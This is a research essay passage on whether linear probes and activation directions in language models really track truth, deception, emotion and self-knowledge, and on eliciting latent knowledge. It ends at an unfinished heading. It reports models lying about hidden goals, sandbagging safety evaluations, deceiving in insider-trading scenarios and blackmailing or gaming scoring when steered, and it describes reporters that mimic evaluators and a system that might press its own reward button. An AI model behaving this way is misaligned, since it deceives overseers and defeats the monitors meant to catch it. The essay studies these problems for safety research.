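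These probes did about as badly on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Training on every data set at once produced a probe that worked on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of general truth directions. But that probe can't represent literal truth, because it classifies true statements as lies when the model is playing a dishonest person. It can't represent whether the model meets the user's expectations either, because it classifies agreement with a mistaken user as a lie. Honesty would fit all the labels, but so would a combination of several properties.

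The labels for sycophantic lies may be wrong. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its belief, so they count changing it as lying. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models often shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it comes from the user. A model told that a mathematician from Berkeley favours answer A may have revised its belief, as a person might. If so, the new answer isn't a lie, and a truth probe is right not to flag it.

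Post-training seems to increase the distance between a model's representations of sycophantic lies and of other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models. This fell to 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The effect probably varies across models, since *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that Gemma-3-12B represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions more similarly than Llama-3.1-8B does.

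### One feature, several features or a mixture?

The studies differ in which look-alikes they can rule out.

| Study | Separated from truth | Still joined to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Truth of the sentence without "not" | Wide belief, ease of verification |
| Marks and Tegmark | Probable text (for probes), close association | Wide belief; probable text (for edits) |
| Bao and colleagues | Sentence form, correctness of earlier examples in the prompt | Wide belief, which they acknowledge |
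| Ying and colleagues | Subject, agreement with the user, meeting expectations | Wide belief, except perhaps in the exam questions |
| Poulis and colleagues | Truth of the sentence without "not", wording of the prompt | Wide belief, the model's own verdict |
| Lu | The model's own verdict | Whatever makes a right answer seem wrong to the model |
| Jayabahu | The answer called for, the letter that expresses it | A stored copy of the prompt |

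We can interpret this evidence in three ways. A model may have one truth feature that probes detect imperfectly, several local features for different kinds of statement, or only a mixture of truth and properties that resemble it, in which case the probe has no single referent. Each interpretation predicts different results.

| Experiment | One truth feature | Several local features | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
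| Train on all kinds of truth except one, then test on that one | The probe works | The probe fails | The probe works only where the look-alike still matches truth |
| Edit along a direction found with one kind of statement, and test another kind | Verdicts change as much as for the first kind | Verdicts hardly change | Verdicts change, and so do guesses about what people believe |
| Change a look-alike while truth stays the same | Some direction that affects verdicts has a steady score | The same, but with a different direction for each kind | Every direction that affects verdicts has a changing score |

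Joint training can succeed whether the model has one truth feature or several. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each kind of truth, all perpendicular, and each inactive on statements of the other kinds. The sum of these directions would classify every kind correctly, even though the model has no general truth feature. The first experiment in the table therefore leaves one kind out. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and their activation edits give it some support.

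For those edits they used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 1.05 and 0.93. Using only factual questions also favoured directions from factual data. Even so, a general truth feature that the model relied on shouldn't have made its answers worse.

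The first reading seems the most plausible for plain factual statements when the probe uses the middle layers of a capable model. Probes generalise across subjects, sentence forms and several kinds of truth, and these results don't require separate features for cities and Spanish words. When the prompt gives the model a reason to answer falsely or defer to someone, the evidence instead favours several partly shared features, at least in chat models.

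Many probes are mixtures, but that doesn't show that the models' own features are mixtures too. In Jayabahu's game, better training data was enough to recover the true value. Lu's results are the best evidence for a mixture in the models themselves, and they would be much stronger evidence if every direction that affects a model's answers followed the model's verdict instead of the facts.

None of these studies shows whether the probes track truth or wide belief. Lu's tests include TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular errors, but the analysis focuses on cases where the model's verdict is wrong. Popular errors that the model rejects and obscure truths that it accepts would be more useful here. The statements about the Great Wall and Reno are probably such cases for most current models. Researchers could train a probe on the list of cities, keep it unchanged, and compare its scores on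 a few hundred statements of each kind. If the rejected popular errors scored higher than the accepted obscure truths, "truth" would be the wrong label for that probe, even if it did well on fiction and Spanish vocabulary.

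## Do deception and emotion features refer to what their labels say?

Whether a model is lying, or is in a state that works like sadness, depends on the model, unlike whether the Danube is longer than the Dnieper. Text can depict these states when the model isn't in them, as when a model that is neither lying nor sad reads a story about a liar or a grieving widow. Researchers mostly use text to produce the states they want to study, so the state and its depiction tend to occur together.

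### Which examples are examples of lying?

A deception probe needs a reference set of lies, but nobody can look up whether a model lied. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The label "deceptive" is therefore a claim about what the model believes and wants.

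Smith and colleagues compare detecting deception in models with research on animals. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens doors. One test is whether it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Smith and colleagues want detectors for behaviour like the poker player's, whereas a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

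Role-play makes the labels even harder to judge. MASK, a benchmark that gives models reasons to lie, includes a prompt that casts the model as a guard who must hide an incident from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but also described the guard's posture and voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The model may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone, just as a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't deceiving the reader.

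In another test, a Gemma model had to answer a dangerous question with a single letter. It gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to frustrate the user, which a competent liar would not admit. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After being told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was so hard to convince otherwise that Smith and colleagues think its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

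If many labels are wrong in these ways, the reference set may contain little deception, and a probe trained on it would resemble the horse probe trained on images without horses. One response is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing the opposite. Smith and colleagues find this promising because known falsehoods are easier to elicit, but fiction is also a problem here, since it isn't clear that a character's lines count as the model's statements.

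### "Pretend you are a deceptive person"

Several recent studies start from probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train one:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply.
2. Run the model on it twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
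3. Record the activations at each token of the reply except the last five, so that the sentence breaks off at about "The blue whale is the".
4. Fit a linear probe that tells which instruction came before the reply.

The design controls well for content, because both classes contain the same words and the sentence stops before it becomes true or false. But because the sentence stops there, the reference set contains no lies. The "deceptive" examples share an instruction to play a deceptive person. That instruction might come with an intention to deceive, but it also comes with the word "deceptive" in the prompt and the portrayal of a shady character.

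The probes nevertheless did well on tests that looked very different from the unfinished sentences they were trained on, with an AUROC above 0.96 on sets that included hidden insider trading and deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations. However, in the insider trading test, the model also has to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona and a boss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can respond to topics related to deception instead of deception itself, and the probes sometimes fired on completely honest replies.

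### Honest replies that look deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They ran two of the probes for Llama-3.3-70B on replies that mislead nobody, so every reply a probe flagged was a false positive. One probe was trained on the instruction pairs above, and the other on scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

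| Kind of reply | Example | Replies flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The Mona Lisa is "utterly-unknown" | 87–100% |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | The Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% |
| An actor rehearsing a liar's line | "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | The human eye can see evil spirits | 4% (instruction pairs), 96% (role-play) |
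| A visiting alien's description | The largest country on Earth is Russia | under 36% |
| Paraphrasing or translating someone's lie | An injured athlete tells the coach the ankle is fine | under 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes can't distinguish a lie from an actor's line, and the results support that. The results are also evidence against the idea that the probes simply detect text about lying, because a translated lie is text about lying too, yet it triggered them far less often than a rehearsed one. This may be because an actor speaks the false line in the first person, whereas a translator only passes it on.

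If the example replies are typical, the role-play probe fits this description in every row, including the alien's, because the alien's statement is true. The probe may detect when the model says something it takes to be false, in character or not. If so, flagging sarcasm is a mistake only because someone labelled the probe "deception". The instruction-pair probe fits less well, because it flagged almost none of the peasant's false beliefs.

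A test with only honest replies can't show whether real lies would have scored even higher. If they would have, a stricter threshold might help. Gupta and colleagues also caution that results may differ with other probes, training data or models. They partly accept the objection that grave risks justify acting on weak evidence. They think weak evidence can justify monitoring a model, but not describing what the monitor has found as an intention.

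### Does the choice of prompt reveal intent?

Natarajan and colleagues defend the stronger description. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception, and the factual statements explained only 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They conclude that the probes must detect intent, because changing the instructions changes the kind of deception the model is supposed to intend, while changing the statements changes only the content.

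This doesn't follow, because a probe that merely recognised the wording of an instruction would also depend heavily on the instruction. The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Suppose that the choice of instruction typically shifts AUROC by 0.10 and the choice of statements by 0.02. If the two effects are independent, instructions account for

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.02²) ≈ 96%

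of the variance. If the researchers had used more similar instructions, which shifted AUROC by only 0.02, the share would be 50%, although the probes would work in exactly the same way. The instructions in this study ranged from white lies to forgery, while the statements were all short and factual.

In a more direct test of intent, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, trained a probe for each type, and tested every probe on replies of all types. The prompts for these replies were worded differently from the training instructions. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe trained for that type was among the three best at detecting it, while chance would give about three of the 16. This is evidence that the probes don't just recognise particular words. However, the model was again following instructions to deceive, so the test can't distinguish intent to deceive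 from obedience to those instructions.

The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that a few general directions for deceptive intent underlie the many types, but those directions could equally be for playing a dishonest role. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that separating the signal for a specific type of deception from a general one needs stronger causal evidence.

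One of their examples is especially hard to explain if the probes detect intent to deceive. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully. The probe trained with the original instructions flags the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the second probe may rely more on whether the stated facts are true. If so, their better probe works partly because it tracks the content of the answer.

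### Lying without an instruction

If a feature labeled "deception" may instead track obedience to an instruction to lie, one remedy is to collect lies the model wasn't told to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B was given scenarios containing a fact and then a question about it. In one set, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out. In the other, the scenario only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another language model sorted the replies into honest and deceptive.

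Luikham used the replies to compute directions for instructed and spontaneous deception. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two settings clearly share something. But even at 0.52, only about 27% (0.52²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, slightly below the 93% accuracy of probes trained on spontaneous deception itself, but this required choosing a favourable combination of tokens. Probes that classified the type of deception did much worse. After training on instructed examples, they identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

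We should expect this pattern if the instructed examples contain both deception and an instruction to deceive. A probe trained on them can detect the instruction instead of the deception, which isn't possible with spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests other explanations: spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, or its noisier labels may have kept the probes from relying on quirks of one setting.

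Activation edits gave a different ranking. When Luikham added the instructed direction for fabrication to spontaneous scenarios, the average fabrication score rose from 6 to 85 out of 100. The spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. When the prompts asked for honesty, the instructed direction raised the score from 0 to 78, and the spontaneous direction raised it to 22. But a direction that works like an instruction to make things up would have the same effect as one that represents an intention to deceive.

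Directions for editing worked best when computed at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that token, probes could hardly detect spontaneous deception (53%, where guessing gives 50%), and the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception were almost perpendicular. As with years of birth, how well probes could decode the information was a poor guide to whether the model used it. The study covers one model and artificial scenarios, and the judge model agreed with a human rater on 82% to 85% of replies.

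### The same denial, true in one model and false in another

The strongest reply to the critics is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which tries to detect statements the model believes are false instead of intent to deceive. The paper counts a model as believing something if clear evidence for it appears in the conversation, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say the opposite, or if the model's training could succeed only by instilling the belief. Most of the 163,016 training examples use the first criterion, which is the simplest.

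Some of their tests use falsehoods that no reader could spot. They studied versions of one Qwen model that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny having it. Two of these models deny having the same goal, but only one is lying. With any written reasoning removed, the visible text has the same structure in both cases. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores when the inserted answer was "Yes" and when it was "No". This comparison separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

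A depiction of lying can't explain that result, because both models produce the same depiction. But the two models have different weights, which might shift a probe's score. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also compared denials within a single model, some about its own goal and some about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was 0.90 or higher for five of eight models, and 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the others. The subject of the question varies in this second comparison, so a probe might react to a topic made familiar by training. Neither comparison is decisive alone, but only a rather contrived look-alike would explain both.

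The exceptions are harder to interpret. One model hides its goal, which is to steer customers towards a particular cloud provider, only from users with business accounts. The probe detects 94% of its false denials to those users, but flags 2% of its denials to users of the free version. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may "believe" that it has no such goal. The worst result is an AUROC of 0.63, for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. They suggest that this model, too, may not believe it has the goal until it sees an example of its own behaviour. The AUROC rises to 0.93 once it has seen one.

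Both explanations are plausible, but if every missed lie counts as a sincere belief, no result could show that the probe is wrong. Researchers therefore need evidence about the belief that doesn't come from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for such evidence in the mathematics case, using another model trained to describe activations. A simpler method, which measured the model's relative readiness to answer "No" to the question about truthfulness, did about as well as the probe. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The feature may therefore be close to a readiness to confess, which a model could have without any plan to deceive.

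### Emotion vectors made from stories

Research on emotion openly starts from depictions. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, collected stories about characters who feel a particular emotion, for each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by taking the model's average activation on the stories about that emotion and subtracting its average on the stories about all the others (described in Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). Every example in the reference set is about a character's emotion, so if samples fix reference, the "sad" vector refers to sadness in whoever the text is about.

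The main axis along which the emotion vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues also took a message from someone who has taken Tylenol for back pain and raised the number of milligrams from safe to dangerous, which shifted the model's activity along this axis. Something in the model evidently tracks how bad the situation is. But the situation is bad for the user, so a judgement that the user is in danger would explain the shift just as well as a state like fear would.

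Activation edits show that the vectors also affect what the model does. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way and to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, while strengthening the "loving" vector made it more sycophantic. A desperate person might well resort to blackmail, but an author who had decided to write a desperate character might also have that character blackmail someone.

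Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as representations of emotion concepts that influence behaviour, and don't claim that the model feels anything. They add that the difference may not matter for understanding the behaviour. That is right for some purposes. If activity along the "desperate" vector predicts blackmail, a monitor can use it regardless of what the vector represents. But the difference matters when the model is writing a novel. The same vectors are active when the model speaks as itself and when it plays a character at a user's request, so the monitor would also raise an alarm over a desperate character's dialogue.

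### What would a feeling have to do?

If a state's causal role determines what it is, as role-based theories of reference hold, we can ask what role a feeling should play and check whether a state plays it. Williams does this for valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of states such as pain, joy and boredom. A state has functional valence if it does what valence does in people and animals, whether or not anyone consciously feels it. Williams assesses the main axis of the emotion vectors and two other candidates.

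Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They then fitted a score μ and a spread σ to each conversation. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With scores of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time. Linear probes on the activations predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted scores did (82.9% against 84.6%).

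Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to find its way through a maze of emojis, where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. The average activations for the two outcomes pointed in nearly opposite directions. Pushing the activations towards the penalty end made the model express more doubt, backtrack more in its reasoning, refuse more requests and use gloomier words. The same edits also produced these effects in copies that had not been trained on the maze, so the axis, which Han and colleagues call a functional welfare axis, existed before the training.

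The table lists the parts of the role that Williams identifies and what the evidence shows for each candidate.

| Part of the role | Emotion axis (Sofroniew) | Happiness scores (Ren) | Welfare axis (Han) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing internal state that is positive or negative and varies in strength | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Arises in a regular way, without a question about it | Shown | Shown | Shown |
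| Motivates the model to seek more of what causes it, or less | Not shown | Partly shown | Not shown |
| Motivates the model to change the state itself, as pain leads people to take painkillers | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Puts unlike options on one scale that guides choice | Untested | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Belongs to the model, not to any character in the text | Some evidence against | Untested | Untested |
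| Biases attention, memory, judgement and sensitivity to losses | Untested | Untested | Untested |

A belief that things are going badly could meet the conditions in the top two rows, so the other rows matter more. The emotion axis does poorly on motivation, because strengthening "happy" and strengthening "sad" both made blackmail less likely. The best evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who let models end a conversation at any point. Models tended to leave conversations they would rate as less happy, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model could also leave because it judges a conversation inappropriate, and that nobody tested whether editing the activity behind the ratings would make the model leave.

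The welfare axis may track progress towards a goal, which isn't the same as feeling good. A calm chess player can follow the state of the game without pleasure or distress. Fitted scores can summarise a model's choices on a common scale even if nothing inside the model computes them. Williams finds better evidence in a study by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who edited a "preference vector" in a Gemma model and so pushed it towards tasks it would otherwise have avoided. But removing the vector hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, and the edit had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

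The evidence about whose emotions the features represent is the most relevant to the problem of depiction. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's, but the model uses the same directions whether the speaker is the assistant, the user or a character in a story. Williams thinks this fits a belief about a character's emotion better than an emotion of the model's own. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's.

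Some philosophers reply that mental states, if there are any here, belong to the persona and not to the model that produces it. On that view, we would expect emotions to change when the persona does. Williams leans towards attributing them to the model, because a few localised directions seem to control which persona it adopts. That looks more like someone keeping a role in mind than like a human personality.

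Williams proposes several experiments to fill the gaps. In the "painkiller test", a model chooses among three buttons without being told what they do. One pushes its activations towards the pleasant end of a candidate axis, another pushes them towards the unpleasant end, and the third does nothing. If the axis carries valence, the model should come to choose the pleasant button more often, especially when it starts from an unpleasant state. Pushing activations towards the unpleasant end of the welfare axis already makes the model reverse its decisions, so it might switch buttons for that reason alone. The push should therefore end before the model chooses again.

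Another proposal includes this safeguard. Researchers would let an untrained model explore the maze, replace every reward and penalty with a push along the welfare axis, and then stop pushing. If the model still sought the "rewarded" emoji, and changed its preference after they reversed the pushes, the axis would play part of the causal role of pleasure and pain.

### When is a self-report about the self?

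Asking the model may not settle what these features refer to, because a self-report that begins with "I" may depend only on the text the model has read. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something inside the model that the input alone doesn't reveal, and it must come from a representation of the model's own processing.

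Some well-known experiments don't meet even the condition on access. Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of actions into two groups according to a model's activations, and found that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues showed that a classifier given only the input words, before the model had processed them, did as well or better. When they defined the groups by an arbitrary direction unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

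An experiment by Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic does meet that condition. Lindsey added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude often missed the injections but rarely reported one that hadn't happened. Singh and colleagues object that in this design, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. These two claims are as hard to tell apart as truth and wide belief on the list of cities.

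Singh and colleagues imagine a feature that responds whenever the activations are unusually large, and that directly makes the model write "my activations were altered". If edits usually enlarge the activations, the report will be reliable. But we have no reason to think that the feature stands for an alteration, because responding to size explains everything it does. To show that it stands for an alteration, we would need to see how it responds to large activations without an edit, and to an edit that leaves the activations at their usual size. Singh and colleagues add that the feature should respond to other relevant disturbances, and that the model should use it, for example to become more cautious.

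To test whether the models were detecting altered activations or just noticing something odd, they added trials in which the activations were unchanged and only the prompt was odd. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Lindsey's result had replicated in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. When the models were given a separate answer for a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

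That is good evidence that these models' reports don't track activation edits specifically. It is weaker evidence against self-monitoring, as Singh and colleagues accept, because a model might detect the content of its internal state without detecting what caused it. The prompt about an obsession presumably changes that state. The researchers also couldn't test Claude, because the version Lindsey used isn't available outside Anthropic.

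The strongest evidence for accurate self-reports comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o to make choices for imaginary people according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much someone buying a flat cares about ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training text, yet the model's reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the weights that governed its choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for new kinds of choice. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from the question alone. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model could then report without using any information about how it makes its choices.

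The same doubt applies to the happiness ratings that Ren and colleagues collected, because the models could read the conversations they were rating. If a second model read the same conversations and gave the same ratings when asked how happy the assistant probably was in each, the text alone would be enough to explain the ratings.

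## Which look-alikes survive every test we can run?

Researchers can separate truth from widespread belief once they think to test for the difference, because popular errors and obscure truths are easy to find. Some other look-alikes are harder to separate. Researchers may be unable to label the examples that would distinguish the two properties, or no such examples may exist. In either case, adding more environments of the usual kind doesn't help.

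### From the strawberry to the button

The labels in a reference set have causes of their own. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes people who want to teach an AI system what a strawberry is. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam. Another, the judge, presses a button on seeing a strawberry there, and the button press labels the scene as a positive example. If the judge watches through the same webcam, each label comes at the end of a chain:

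strawberry on the pedestal → webcam image → judge's opinion → button press

The system should learn the first link, but the later ones also fit most of the labels. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that if a system took "strawberry" to mean a pattern of pixels, it might pursue its goal by putting a picture in front of its webcam. The table shows which events distinguish which links.

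| Event | Strawberry there? | Image of a strawberry? | Judge thinks so? | Button pressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real strawberry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A strawberry under a napkin, which the judge saw someone cover | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A photograph whose edges the judge can see | no | yes | no | no |
| A good plastic strawberry | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A scarf, and the judge's finger slips | no | no | no | yes |

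The plastic strawberry is the hardest case because it gets a positive label. It separates the presence of a strawberry from the judge's opinion, but its label supports the opinion. Suppose 1,000 labelled scenes include 10 convincing plastic strawberries and 2 slips of the finger. The presence of a strawberry fits 988 labels, the judge's opinion fits 998, and the button press fits all 1,000. Arbital argues that a later link in this causal chain will fit the labels better if the learner understands it well enough, because the earlier links affect the label only through the later ones.

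The system can make the problem worse by running its own experiments. If it builds a robot that presses the button while the pedestal is empty, the scene gets a positive label, which supports the hypothesis that only the button matters.

Researchers can correct the label on the plastic strawberry if somebody knows it is plastic. The correction rules out the judge's opinion as a look-alike, but it leaves the opinion of the better-informed person who supplied the new label. What the labeller would say is therefore the last look-alike to be ruled out, because whoever supplies the labels agrees with all of them.

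The problem is milder when people control the facts. Whoever bought the plastic strawberry knows what it is, and Jayabahu knew the value of the access flag because the experiment set it. Researchers can then mislead a labeller and check whether a feature matches the labeller's answer or the facts. They still have to assume that the feature behaves the same way on questions nobody can answer.

### A reporter that gives the human answer

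The same difficulty arises when we want a model to report something we can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report this.

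Suppose we train a "reporter" to answer questions using the model's internal activity, much as a probe does. *Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the model's whole picture of events into human terms. The human simulator converts only the predicted observations, such as camera footage, and infers the rest as a person would. The two give the same answers whenever a person can judge correctly from the footage, and we have reliable labels only for those questions.

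ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that would distinguish a truthful reporter from a human simulator. In one, a diamond is safe, while in the other, somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds because the observations are identical. One proposed strategy was therefore to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. But a reporter might also earn this reward by following human judgement and varying its answers slightly with an irrelevant hidden fact, such as the temperature in the next room.

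*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this problem. An agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches an evaluator's opinion and 0 otherwise, and an answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is gone, but 95% sure that the evaluator will think it is there. An honest answer then earns 0.05 on average and a dishonest one 0.95. If the evaluator instead made random mistakes 10% of the time, the honest answer would earn 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, and the dishonest one 0.18.

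The first theorem generalises this. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximises the reward under all changes to its environment simulates the evaluator. The second theorem shows that even perfect feedback in training doesn't guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training environments, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

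The second theorem assumes that training doesn't favour any agent over others that do equally well in the training environments. Real training methods do favour some solutions, and the theorem doesn't predict which. Both results also concern training based on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability methods to provide feedback, which could avoid the problem unless the probe providing the feedback was trained on the same evaluator's labels.

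Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got a more hopeful result in an early experiment, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained probes on the "Alice" prompts, where the model's output matches the truth, and tested them on the "Bob" prompts.

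In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead.

This separates truth from the model's output, but not from what Alice would say, because the models learned to answer correctly as Alice. Another test makes this look-alike plausible. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts didn't follow the model's output on Alice's prompts, so the models seem to keep Bob's answers available even when they answer as Alice. A model that computed both characters' answers every time could produce all these results. Making Alice wrong about a subject the model learned before fine-tuning would help separate truth from what Alice would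 say.

More recent tests used look-alikes that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to get correct answers from Llama 3.1 models without labels, or with labels only for easy questions. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing a solution's tense lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points for most methods. Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

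*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use evaluators' limits by training a model with evaluators of varying reliability, telling it how reliable each one is, and later asking for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. This is sensible because the differences between weak and strong evaluators show how judgements change as evaluators improve. But no ideal evaluator supplied any labels, so the training data can't distinguish the ideal from an evaluator slightly better than the best available.

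### When the model divides things up differently

These examples assume that the model has some state for whether the diamond is there. Friedl and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit by giving the agent and its developers the same set of variables. They acknowledge that it is unclear what would be an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

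Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines an AI system whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the system's model of the world, every carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and the programmers define diamond as type-6 objects each bonded to four others. The definition works until the system has to explain evidence for nuclear physics. A better model would contain protons and neutrons but no type-6 objects.

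We would want the system to decide that the old type 6 was really a nucleus with six protons. But if it can consider only worlds made of basic atoms, its best explanation of the evidence may be that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics. In that case, it would try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes translating between the models with a function φ. For each state of the new model, φ gives a probability for every state of the old one. A nucleus with six protons and six neutrons should count as carbon with probability 1, and one with seven protons with probability 0. Carbon-14, with six protons and eight neutrons, is the difficult case because the old model had no neutrons, so nobody had to decide whether a nucleus with two extra neutrons was still carbon.

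The paper's goal is for the structure of the two models to determine φ. This would probably favour counting carbon-14 as carbon, since it forms the same chemical bonds. Arbital argues that such decisions also depend on what we value, and compares this one to deciding whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

A language model might have a similar mismatch with our concept of truth. It could have separate states for what reference works assert, what a narrator presents as fact and what follows from the prompt, but none for truth itself. These states would all classify statements about Tokyo the same way but differ on statements about Frodo. Testing more statements about cities wouldn't show which state to call "truth", just as examining more ordinary diamonds wouldn't settle the status of carbon-14.

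In some cases, a translation must exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but use different hidden variables. They prove when one agent's hidden variable must be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must make separate parts of the data independent, and each part must be enough to recover it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Once we know the temperature, a sample from one corner doesn't help us predict a sample from another, and either sample is enough to measure the temperature. The guarantee still holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

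### Plus and quus

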